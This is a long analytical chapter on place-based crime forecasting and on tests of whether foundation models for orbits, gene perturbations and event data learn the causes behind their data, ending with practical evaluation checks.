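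The low hit rates of Plainfield's software sound worse than they are. In the silent test in Southwest Los Angeles, which the program won, only about 1% of its boxes contained a crime during a shift, because crime is rare in any one block-sized area. Plainfield's software also issued about 80 predictions a day, while the whole city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most predictions had to fail. The Markup did not compare the predictions with randomly chosen boxes or a map of last year's crimes, which would be needed to judge how well the software ranked places. The figures are still damning for a buyer, since officers following the burglary predictions would have visited about a thousand boxes for each burglary. Plainfield's police told The Markup that they had never used the software to direct patrols.

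The Markup asked 38 police departments for data on where officers went, but only Plainfield supplied more than one day's worth, so The Markup could not run the same check elsewhere. The company responded to charges of racial bias by saying that its algorithm uses no data on race (The Markup, 2021). The version Lum and Isaac ran on Oakland's records also used no data on race.

### Place-based forecasting in 2025 and 2026

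Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime prediction code. Those customers moved to its ResourceRouter product, and SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024. The company credits new features, though the transfers from Geolitica may account for part of the growth. It sells ResourceRouter as a patrol management tool that shows officers warrants, gate codes and zones to focus on. The shareholder letter in SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes four main product lines, and ResourceRouter is not among them.

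The R Street Institute concludes that police forces have largely given up stand-alone crime forecasting, while companies build similar functions into larger systems. It cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strictest standard of evidence. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. The European Union's ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that predict crimes by profiling individuals but leaves place-based forecasts largely unaffected.

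The R Street Institute finds better evidence for risk terrain modelling, which maps features that tend to be associated with crime, such as vacant buildings and liquor stores. The Markup reports that such an analysis in Newark, New Jersey, linked many serious assaults to vacant lots, and that community groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces. This approach acts on the background rate, so it can work whether or not one crime triggers another.

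In August 2025, the UK technology ministry invited proposals for an interactive crime map of England and Wales, to be running by 2030, according to MLex's *UK aims to have AI tool to help predict and prevent crime* (2025). The government put £4 million into the first prototypes, which are to combine data from police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. In April 2026 the work became part of a wider £50 million programme, according to *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026). Amnesty International UK's *Ban predictive policing* says that almost three-quarters of British police forces already use technology to "predict crime", and calls for a ban.

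The planned crime map is meant to cover knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour, according to UKRI's *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* Victims report much of the theft, but officers find many illegal knives by searching people, so the number of knife offences on the map will depend partly on where officers patrolled because of the previous map. The teams building the map could measure that effect if the police logged every patrol and sent some patrols to randomly chosen places.

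## Tests of what foundation models learn about the process behind their data

Marsan could check PredPol's method by looking at its background rate and kernel, but a foundation model has neither. To find out whether such a model has learned the process behind its data as well as the pattern, researchers usually choose a field where they know the process exactly. They train a model on data from that field, then test it on new tasks that are easy for anyone who knows the process.

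Planetary motion suits these tests well. Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also lets us calculate what they can't tell us, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet or how the planet's orbit would change if the sun were twice as heavy.

### An orbit model without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position from the earlier ones. For solar systems outside the training data, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, the squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that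 of repeating the last known position.

They then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a small new dataset, to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law this force is G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of the real solar system, the model received the correct force at 1% of the points on each orbit and had to predict the rest, which it did poorly. A simple comparison method did well with the same known forces by looking up the two most similar points where the force was given, but it received the masses and relative positions directly.

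Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the model's predictions. Each sample gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the comparison method's predictions in all five samples.

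They conclude that the model behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If the network's errors are irregular, no short formula will fit them, and the search will return a different odd formula for each sample. The result is good evidence that the network did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it followed a different law for each sample.

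The size of the force is also a problem. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues added two labelled points from every test orbit to the training data, but the network could use these only by memorizing them. This objection does not apply to the test on the real solar system, where they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. Nor does it apply to another run, in which pairs of bodies had similar masses and their motion revealed both. The formula in that run was m₁/e^r, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

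### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail to predict forces for reasons specific to that task, so Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe, which uses many made-up tasks. An inductive bias is a model's tendency to settle on certain kinds of function. The probe gives the model a few examples of a new quantity and checks whether the model extrapolates as though that quantity depended on the true state of the process, such as the position of a piece on a board.

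The simplest case is a walker on a line of numbered positions who starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. A model trained on sequences of moves never sees the position. The probe then works as follows:

1. Researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the model on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. The model predicts the labels of other sequences.
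4. They return to the original model and repeat the steps with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The invented example below shows four such rounds, with predictions from a model that uses the walker's position and a model that uses the last move.

| Moves | Final position | Labels from the model that uses position | Labels from the model that uses the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
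| Right, right, left | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The probe's first measure, R-IB (the inductive bias towards respecting state), is the probability that two sequences in the same state get the same label. Its second, D-IB (the inductive bias towards distinguishing state), is the probability that two sequences in different states get different labels. The model that uses position always gives the first two sequences the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its label for the third sequence differs from each of the others half the time, as random labels should, so its D-IB is 0.5, the best possible. The model that uses the last move has an R-IB of 0.5. Its D-IB is only 0.25, because its label for the third sequence never differs from the first's and differs from the second's half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect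 and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a model that always gave the label 1 would have a perfect R-IB.

The probe does not measure accuracy. If none of the 100 examples ended at position 3, a model could reasonably guess either label for that position, but it should guess the same label for every sequence that ends there.

For orbits, the made-up quantities were linear functions of a planet's state, which includes its mass, relative position and relative velocity. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were nearly identical.

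### Grouping by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on five kinds of network. The transformer can look back over the whole sequence at each step, while the other four carry a running memory forward. The researchers trained each kind on the walker's moves and on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place tiles on an 8 by 8 board. The networks' top prediction for the next move was always legal on the line with five positions, and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives R-IB first and D-IB second. The untrained networks started the probe from random values.

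| Network | Five-position line | Othello | Othello, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

Training on 20 million games did not change the transformer's R-IB in Othello but lowered its D-IB, so the trained network lumped more boards together than the untrained one did. Training also lowered D-IB in the other four networks.

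This seems to happen because a model can predict a legal next move without knowing the full state. On the five-position line, the walker can make all three moves from positions 2, 3 and 4, so the model needs to know only whether the walker is at an end. Vafa and colleagues split the D-IB scores by whether states allow the same legal moves, and found that every network was worse at distinguishing states that do. For the transformer in Othello, the score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often drew an incorrect board that had the right set of legal moves.

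This matters beyond board games, because training on prediction pushes a model to separate two histories only if they lead to different predictions. Burglary is contagious in one of the invented towns and merely reveals high-risk households in the other, but the same record always leads to the same forecast in both. Training on such records would not push a model to tell the towns apart.

One weakness of the probe is that its scores depend on the settings. When the number of fine-tuning examples increased from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

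Vafa and colleagues also claim that networks with better probe scores do better on real new tasks, such as judging which colour has more tiles on the board. They combine the two measures as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations with performance of 0.46 to 0.97, without saying whether these are positive or negative. The scores in their own tables give correlations of that size in the wrong direction, with higher combined scores going with lower accuracy across the ten trained and untrained networks. The formula gives high scores to networks that answer nearly every sequence differently. The untrained RNN, which was among the least accurate networks, scores 22.8, while no other network scores more than about 4.5. Training on games improved all five networks on all three new tasks, and raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles from 75% to 96%. The probe is therefore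 informative about how a network groups histories, but it is not yet a guide to how useful the network will be.

### Language models that have read about Newton

Unlike the orbit model, which was trained only on coordinates, language models are trained on a lot of text about gravity. In a small extra experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on five simulated solar systems. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and gave the force at 10 of them. It labeled these values "outcomes" and did not mention force.

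The task is easy for anyone who tries the inverse-square law. In the published example, the first two labelled outcomes are about 0.00002908 and 0.00002909. Multiplying each by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at the last position gives 0.0000323, and the same calculation fills in the other blanks.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit model, but they were not Newton's law. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, so the experiment mainly tested whether they would recognize an unlabelled case of it. The experiment used only five solar systems and one wording of the prompt, and much stronger models have replaced all three since 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models would do.

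### Was the training set-up to blame?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed partly because of how its data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Before training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words, so the network has to learn from examples which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the published model's internal representation of the bins matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents distances poorly can hardly learn a force that depends on them.

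They therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than ones that used bins. But a network given the last 100 positions still did not represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), compared with about 0.9 for the force. When they gave the network only the last two positions, the result reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

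The reason is that Newton's law gives the next position approximately as

next = 2 × current − previous − Δ² × GM × current / r³,

where the positions are measured from the sun, Δ is the time between them, M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's current distance. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something equivalent to the last term, which is the effect of the force. One that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it round. It also predicts better, because noise in single positions matters less when there are many of them. In a forecasting contest, the network that represents the ellipse would therefore beat the one that represents the force.

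The remedy relies on simplified simulations in which every sun has the same mass. In the original data the masses varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to determine the mass, so the network would need at least a third. Liu and colleagues also had to know in advance that the motion depends only on recent positions. The restriction to two positions is much like the Omori law in ETAS, in that people who understood the process built part of it into the model.

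Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the prediction task but added physical training signals to a network of about the same size. In one version, the network also had to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts did not use this estimate, yet the average squared error of the forecast positions over five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14.

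Force predictions improved less. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each version on 25 labelled points per orbit and scored the direction of the predicted force by its cosine, which is 1 for the right direction and 0 for one at right angles to it. The plain network scored 0.34. The best of nine versions scored 0.54, an error of about 57 degrees, and only 0.41 when the star's mass doubled. Each score comes from a single training run. The version that forecast positions best was not the one that predicted force directions best, so choosing by forecast would again have meant choosing a worse account of the force.

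*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports a clearer success with video models trained on swinging pendulums. The pendulum's motion includes a small nonlinear correction that matters mainly for wide swings. This correction made up 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training clips, and most of it came from the 1% of clips with swings beyond 45 degrees. Five models still reproduced it when they received two seconds of earlier motion. Without that history, their results diverged. Models trained on prediction can therefore pick up even a weak and rare part of a physical law. But these models had to continue a motion, as in training, whereas the orbit model was tested on a new task.

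A network may contain the law and still fail on a new question, because a few labelled points may be too few to bring the law out. Other researchers have read the Othello board from the internal values of networks trained on games. Vafa and colleagues reply that researchers can often read out several different descriptions of the board, and that this does not show which one the network uses. Their reply seems right for anyone who wants to apply the model. An astronomer who asks what would happen if a star were twice as heavy gains nothing from a law that is in the network but does not affect its answer.

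### Predicting what happens when a gene is changed

The same question arises in biology, where single-cell foundation models train on measurements of how active thousands of genes are in each of millions of cells. According to their developers, two of these models, scGPT and scFoundation, can also predict how the activity of other genes changes when researchers switch one gene off or turn it up. This is a prediction about an intervention, unlike a forecast of the next earthquake.

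Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models on data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. The main baseline was a rule that adds up the separate effects. If one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and another raises it by 1, the rule predicts 3 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule. They were also no better at finding cases where the joint effect differs from the sum than a rule that always predicts no change.

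For genes that researchers had not changed in the training data, no deep-learning model consistently beat the average response to changing the other genes. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction regardless of which gene had been changed. A linear model that used data from a similar experiment on another type of cell consistently performed best, while training on measurements of undisturbed cells gave little advantage over random numbers. This is what one would expect if such measurements, like crime records, leave several causal explanations open. The data came from only four datasets, all of cancer cells, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not try to improve the data's quality.

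Other researchers dispute the scoring. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compares 13 scores on 14 datasets and finds that common ones, including the mean squared error, are often poor at distinguishing good predictions from uninformative ones. On better-calibrated scores, deep-learning models beat the average response and the linear model, and sometimes the adding rule as well. A related problem appears in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), where every model came close to the genes' overall activity after a perturbation but predicted the change in activity only modestly well. In *Systema*, however, simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats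 the matter as undecided.

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found another fault in the scoring. Many methods predict one result per changed gene, and the scoring software copies it once for every measured cell. A significance test then treats the copies as independent evidence, though they add no information. With 100 copies and 100 undisturbed cells, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times larger. One of their four scores was especially sensitive to the problem, and the method that scored best on it changed in 87% of comparisons when they counted more genes.

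Allowing for this, they compared eight methods on six datasets. The best was a random forest, a standard statistical method, using a catalogue of what biologists already know about each gene. A random forest using scFoundation's learned descriptions of the genes came second, so those descriptions do contain useful information.

Such contests can't show whether a model follows the real links between genes, because biologists don't know all the links in a real cell. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, therefore simulated cells with 128 genes and known links between them. They trained scGPT on eight million undisturbed cells, connected it to a second network and fine-tuned the pair on a million cells in which one gene had been changed. The combined model predicted the direction of the main responses fairly well, with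 a correlation of 0.70, but its error over all genes was larger than the error from predicting the average response.

They then traced each prediction back through the model to find which inputs had influenced it most. On the simpler task of naming a real cell's type, the influential genes matched the known markers of each type much better than the most active genes did. On the simulated network, the traces recovered the direct links far less well than a plain comparison of changed and unchanged cells did. Traces to the changed gene's normal activity found direct links slightly more often than chance would, but did not show whether a link raised or lowered the other gene's activity.

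How good the traces look also depends on the comparison. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues imagined a biologist who knows the direct links only among the six genes that respond most to each change. The traces did clearly better than randomly chosen genes, but not significantly better than randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. They picked out the genes that respond strongly but did not separate those that the changed gene acts on directly from those it affects through others. A biologist who ran only the easier comparison would probably conclude that the model had learned the network.

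## Judging a foundation model on event data from a new field

Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues (2025) describe FIM-PP, a foundation model for event records, in *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models*. They trained it entirely on simulated events, most from self-exciting processes. A user gives it up to 2,000 sequences from a new field, such as the review histories of 2,000 customers, and the start of one more sequence. FIM-PP returns the intensity for that last sequence without any fitting. Users can also tune it on the new data, which takes a few minutes.

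### A model trained on simulated bursts

To make each training process, Berghaus and colleagues picked one of the six combinations below, drew its constants at random and simulated many sequences of events. They gave the network all but one of the sequences and trained it to assign a high log-likelihood to the one left out. Seismologists also use log-likelihood to score forecasting contests. The training set contained 72,000 processes.

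| Background rate | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential decay, each type of event affecting only itself |
| Constant | Exponential decay |
| Regular wave | Exponential decay |
| High near the start, then fading | Exponential decay |
| Constant | A hump after a short delay |
| Constant | None |

A process could have up to 22 types of event, such as reviews of different kinds of product. For each pair of types, a random draw decided whether events of one type raised the rate of the other, lowered it or left it unchanged. Where there was an effect, it raised the rate in nine cases out of ten.

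After each event, the network computes three numbers, μ, α and β, from the whole history and the example sequences. Until the next event, the intensity is

λ(t) = μ + (α − μ) e^(−β(t − last event)).

The intensity starts at α and moves towards μ at a speed set by β. A self-exciting model with an exponential kernel has the same form between events, but its μ is a fixed background rate. In FIM-PP, μ can change after every event, so it is only the level the intensity is currently moving towards. Researchers cannot calculate a branching ratio from it as they would from a fitted kernel.

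Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On Foundation Models for Temporal Point Processes to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that users could analyse how different types of event excite or inhibit one another. That would extend the causal reading of self-exciting models to any field whose data someone analyses with the foundation model, FIM-PP.

### Which causes the training data can express

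FIM-PP's assumption of triggering is in the list of simulated processes it was trained on, rather than in a formula, as it would be in a self-exciting model. The list is public, but Berghaus and colleagues write that they chose the ranges of the constants "more or less arbitrarily", so that the sequences would look realistic. They then kept the ranges fixed to avoid tuning them to the test data.

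The list includes some clustering without triggering. In processes with a single type of event, the random draw often switched the kernel off, leaving events that followed only a regular wave or an early peak. With 22 types there are 484 possible effects, so almost every process with a kernel contained some triggering.

All the sequences of one simulated process share the same background, so the training data contain no town where some households run a higher risk than others, and no street where a crew of burglars comes and goes at random. If one sequence has far more events than another from the same process, the only possible reasons are triggering and chance. A network trained on such data should learn to raise its forecast for a household with many past burglaries. That forecast would be sensible in a real town too, but in the simulated data the reason for it is nearly always triggering.

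*Amortized Variational Inference of Latent Intensities from Replicated Point Patterns* (2026) describes a network trained on the opposite assumption, that no event affects any other. Each training task consists of several records that share one hidden rate. A network trained this way can describe a burst only as a rise in that rate. If someone gave both networks the same burglary records, they might well forecast about equally well, but whoever simulated the training data would already have chosen between triggering and a shared cause.

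### Results on real records

Berghaus and colleagues tested FIM-PP on five public datasets: taxi trips in New York, clicks on the shopping site Taobao, badges awarded to users of the programming site Stack Overflow, Amazon reviews and retweets. They compared it with seven neural models that other researchers had trained separately on each dataset. The table gives the error for the next 20 events, where lower is better. The error is measured by how much adding, deleting and changing of events it takes to turn the predicted sequence into the real one.

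| Dataset | Best of the seven rivals | FIM-PP, not tuned | FIM-PP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 21.0 | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| Taobao | 44.3 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| Stack Overflow | 41.2 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| Amazon | 37.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Retweets | 60.5 | 60.2 | 59.4 |

Without tuning, FIM-PP outperformed the best competing model only on retweets. After tuning, it did so on four datasets but still performed much worse on Taobao, which the paper's main results table omits.

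The taxi data show how the training distribution limits the model. Many of the taxi sequences alternate almost perfectly between two types of event, and no process in the training data does that. Without tuning, FIM-PP predicted the type of the next event correctly 47% of the time, while the rival models did so about 91% of the time. Tuning raised FIM-PP's accuracy to 91%.

None of the seven rivals was a classical self-exciting model. *EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) added one, and its timing errors over the next five events were lower than even the tuned FIM-PP's on Stack Overflow and retweets. It did much worse on Amazon reviews. *EVIL* also describes a short program that language models wrote by repeatedly changing a simple starting program and keeping the changes that scored well. The program averages the usual gaps between events and counts which event types tend to follow which. It does not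 model triggering, yet a version developed only on the kind of simulated data used for FIM-PP predicted the next five events better than the untuned FIM-PP on three of the five datasets. Good predictions on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model has identified what causes the events.

The largest outside test is in *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* (2026), by Spaeh, Jaffe and colleagues at the software company Celonis. They trained a competing foundation model, FEP, on 696 real event logs and compared it with FIM-PP on 50 others. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the type of the next event. The GRU is a standard neural network that they trained on each log separately.

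| Model | Easy logs | Moderate logs | Hard logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 83% | 66% | 37% |
| FIM-PP, not tuned | 30% | 38% | 14% |
| FIM-PP, tuned | 57% | 53% | 32% |
| FEP, not tuned | 82% | 64% | 35% |

Researchers may not get the best results from a rival's model when they compare it with their own, and Spaeh and colleagues tuned FIM-PP on at most 500 sequences per log. But they also merged rare event types for FIM-PP, which made its task easier. The gap is probably too large for these choices to explain fully.

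### Has anyone tested it on other causes?

In some of Spaeh and colleagues' 50 test logs, the events clearly do not trigger one another. Twelve of the logs come from environmental monitoring, a field absent from FEP's training data. In the American drought log, an event is a change in a state's drought category. Rain and heat drive these changes, so one does not trigger the next. FIM-PP predicted the next category correctly 37% of the time, and 32% after tuning, compared with 73% for the GRU and 74% for FEP. On a log of river levels, FIM-PP scored 12%, and 49% after tuning, while FEP scored 84%.

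These figures are good evidence that FEP can forecast in a field it wasn't trained on, and that FIM-PP often can't. They don't show whether either model gets the cause right, because Spaeh and colleagues scored only predictions. FEP finds earlier moments in the new log that resemble the present one and combines what happened next. A method like that can forecast droughts well without any account of their causes.

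Berghaus and colleagues compared FIM-PP's intensity with the true one on simulated events, where the cause is known. The two matched closely for a steady rate without triggering and for a background that peaks early and fades, both of which are kinds of process that the training data cover. They also matched closely for a slow power-law kernel, which the training data did not include. None of these studies tested FIM-PP on a record with a hidden rate that changes at random, such as the street with the crew, to see whether it attributed the crew's effect to triggering.

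### Time-series models outside their training data

Many organisations store events as hourly or daily totals. General time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, can forecast these totals because they continue any list of numbers. Their developers usually test them on public datasets from the same archives that supply the training data.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, avoided this overlap by testing only on data from 2026, after the release of every model in the comparison. They compared six pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3, with four classical methods and three methods trained on each dataset. The pretrained models won on five of seven groups of series (daily, weekly and monthly views of Wikipedia pages, hourly weather, and hourly air quality). On Danish electricity, Theta,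 a classical method that won a forecasting competition in 2000, had the best average rank, but the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method beat repeating the value from a week earlier.

The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Wikipedia views also make up most of TimesFM's training data, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that TimesFM's lead over Chronos was much larger on Wikipedia than elsewhere. The regularity of the series did not explain where pretrained models did well. A model tested on later dates cannot have seen the answers, but it may still have trained on data from the same field. Chronos-2 ranked first on weather, which may be a milder case, because the original Chronos was trained partly on the same kind of weather data.

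A model's familiarity with a field is a separate problem from its memory of particular series. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of such memory using American rain gauges. Some gauges were in Chronos's training files, and others from the same network and years were not. If anything, Chronos forecast the gauges in its training files slightly worse than the others. After adjusting for how hard each series was to forecast, Yang and colleagues calculated that having seen a gauge could have lowered the model's loss by at most about 5 or 6%. They also planted copies of series in training data. The models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to forecast a copied series noticeably better, except Moirai, which showed no effect after 320. Chronos had probably seen each day of the gauge records about once.

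This is reassuring for rain gauges, but it covers only one kind of data and one family of models. In 2024, Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without the series that overlapped with their benchmark, and the original model scored better than the retrained one on most of the affected datasets.

Yang and colleagues also found a fault in the usual scores that matters for forecasting rare events. About 73% of the days were dry, so the models' median forecast was nearly always zero. One Chronos model and a constant forecast of no rain both scored 0.6398 on the common error measure. A street with 0.04 burglaries a day has none on about 96% of days, so the same measure could not distinguish a good model of that street from one that always predicts zero.

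### Two simulated records and three questions

A tester can check a model's account of the cause by simulating records for which the right answers are known. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers.

Both records average 100 events a day. The first has 50 background events a day, and each event directly triggers an average of 0.5 more (n = 0.5), with a mean delay of 15 minutes. In the second, no event triggers another. A coin toss at midnight sets the day's mean rate at about 83 or about 117 events.

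The daily counts have a variance near 400 in both records. In the first, the variance is 100/0.25 = 400. In the second, where each day's mean rate is 17 above or below 100, it is 100 + 17² = 389. The shortcut that estimates n from the mean and variance therefore gives about 0.5 for both.

| Question | Right answer for the record with triggering | Right answer for the record with two kinds of day |
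|---|---|---|
| How many events tomorrow? | 100, give or take 20 | 100, give or take 20 |
| If 70 events happened by noon today, how many more by midnight? | About 50 | About 59 |
| If someone prevents 10 background events, how many fewer in total? | About 20 | 10 |

A model that answers the first question correctly has measured the average and the spread, which don't identify the cause. The second question is more informative. If there are two kinds of day, 70 events by noon almost certainly mean a busy day, so the afternoon will be busy too. If events trigger one another, most families of events die out within an hour or two, so a busy morning hardly affects the afternoon. A model that gets both answers right has detected a real difference between the records.

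The model could still fail the third question, because FIM-PP and the time-series models only forecast and have no input for prevention. A workaround is to delete events from the history and see how the forecast changes. This works in the record with triggering, where each event has one descendant on average. Deleting an event just after it happened should lower the forecast by one, so ten such deletions remove about 20 events in total, the ten deleted and about ten descendants.

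In the other record, the method fails even if the model forecasts perfectly. Suppose 50 events have happened by noon. The day could be of either kind, and the best forecast for the afternoon is about 51. If the tester deletes ten of the morning's events, the remaining 40 suggest a quiet day, and the best forecast falls to about 42. The method therefore estimates that preventing the ten events would remove 19 in total, almost the same as with triggering. But the coin toss at midnight had already set the rate, so preventing ten events would remove only those ten.

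A tester can put the third question to a language model in words. If the model answers 20 for the first record and 10 for the second, it has used the records to tell the causes apart, at least in this case. If it answers 20 for both, it has probably assumed triggering, and if it answers 10 for both, it has treated every event as independent. The tester should repeat the test with many pairs of records and different values of n, because one correct pair of answers could be luck.

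This pair of records is easy to tell apart from the event times. Just after an event, the expected rate is about 172 a day in the record with triggering and 103 in the other. The invented burglary boxes, one self-exciting and one with a crew, are harder to tell apart because their average rates and covariances match. For the two towns of households, no record can determine the answer, so the right response is a range. If a model gives a single figure, that figure must have come from its training.

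### Five checks, cheapest first

The histories of the earthquake, market and crime models suggest five checks to make before using a foundation model on event data from a new field. If a model fails an early check, the later ones are seldom worth running.

**Checking who recorded the events, and how, can reveal false patterns.** An exchange's timestamps can make independent trades look triggered, and police patrols can add crimes to the data used to plan the next patrols. The Japanese earthquake data that machine-learning researchers used have a similar fault. Stockman and colleagues point out that the data include earthquakes from magnitude 2.5 until 2009, when the US Geological Survey changed what it collected, and only those above 4.0 afterwards. A neural network could easily learn, wrongly, that Japan had fewer earthquakes after 2009. This check takes little more than reading the documentation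 and talking to the people who enter the data.

The data should be split by date. Neural networks lost most of their apparent gain on the Japanese earthquakes once Stockman and colleagues corrected the split and restored the missing months. For a foundation model, the test period should also begin after the model's release. Choosing a source that nobody seems to have used is not enough, according to *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), because many developers do not publish their training data and a future version of the model may include the test. The main drawback is the wait for new data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only eight months of 2026 to score monthly forecasts on, whereas the usual test covers 18.

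A good test compares the foundation model with the field's best specialist model, such as ETAS for earthquakes, and with a simple rule, such as a map of a full year of crimes for burglary. This takes someone who knows the field, but it can require little computing. Berghaus's short program took about 15 minutes and less than a dollar to develop. It made its predictions in 5 seconds on an ordinary processor, while FIM-PP took 16 minutes on a specialised chip.

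One check is to fit a rival model that assumes a different cause. *Divide-and-Conquer Neural Bayes Estimation for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Point Process Models* (2026) compares a self-exciting model of whale calls with one in which a hidden rate varies from place to place and no call triggers another. The self-exciting model forecast most 15-minute intervals better, so recent calls help to forecast the next ones. However, the rival did not model change over time and only carried its latest map forward. A rival whose hidden rate also changed over time might have done as well. Building a fair rival may take a statistician weeks, and if the two models forecast equally well, the user still learns that the records do not settle the cause.

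The easiest way to test the model is to use a change that has already happened, such as a halt in trading or a company shutting down a well. The user makes a forecast from the data before the change and checks whether it holds afterwards. If the forecast fails, something in the model was wrong for the new conditions, though other things may have changed on the same date. A harder test is to prevent some events at random and count what follows. This takes a very large trial where events only weakly trigger others, as seems to be the case for burglary in Los Angeles.

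How many of these checks a user needs depends on the decision.

| Use | Does it need the right cause? | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting insurance claims, or how many officers to have on duty | No, as long as conditions stay the same | First three |
| Choosing streets for patrols | No, but it needs evidence that patrols work there, and a record of where they went | First three, then a randomized trial of patrols |
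| Working out how many later crimes one prevented crime would save | Yes | All five |
| Deciding whether to halt trading, or to stop pumping fluid into a well | Yes | All five, though often only a past change is available for the last |

Forecast scores are also most tempting for the last two uses, because a score takes an afternoon to compute and a trial may take years. A police force that can't afford a trial can still use the model to plan shifts, as long as it doesn't base its budget on the model's estimate of prevented follow-up crimes.
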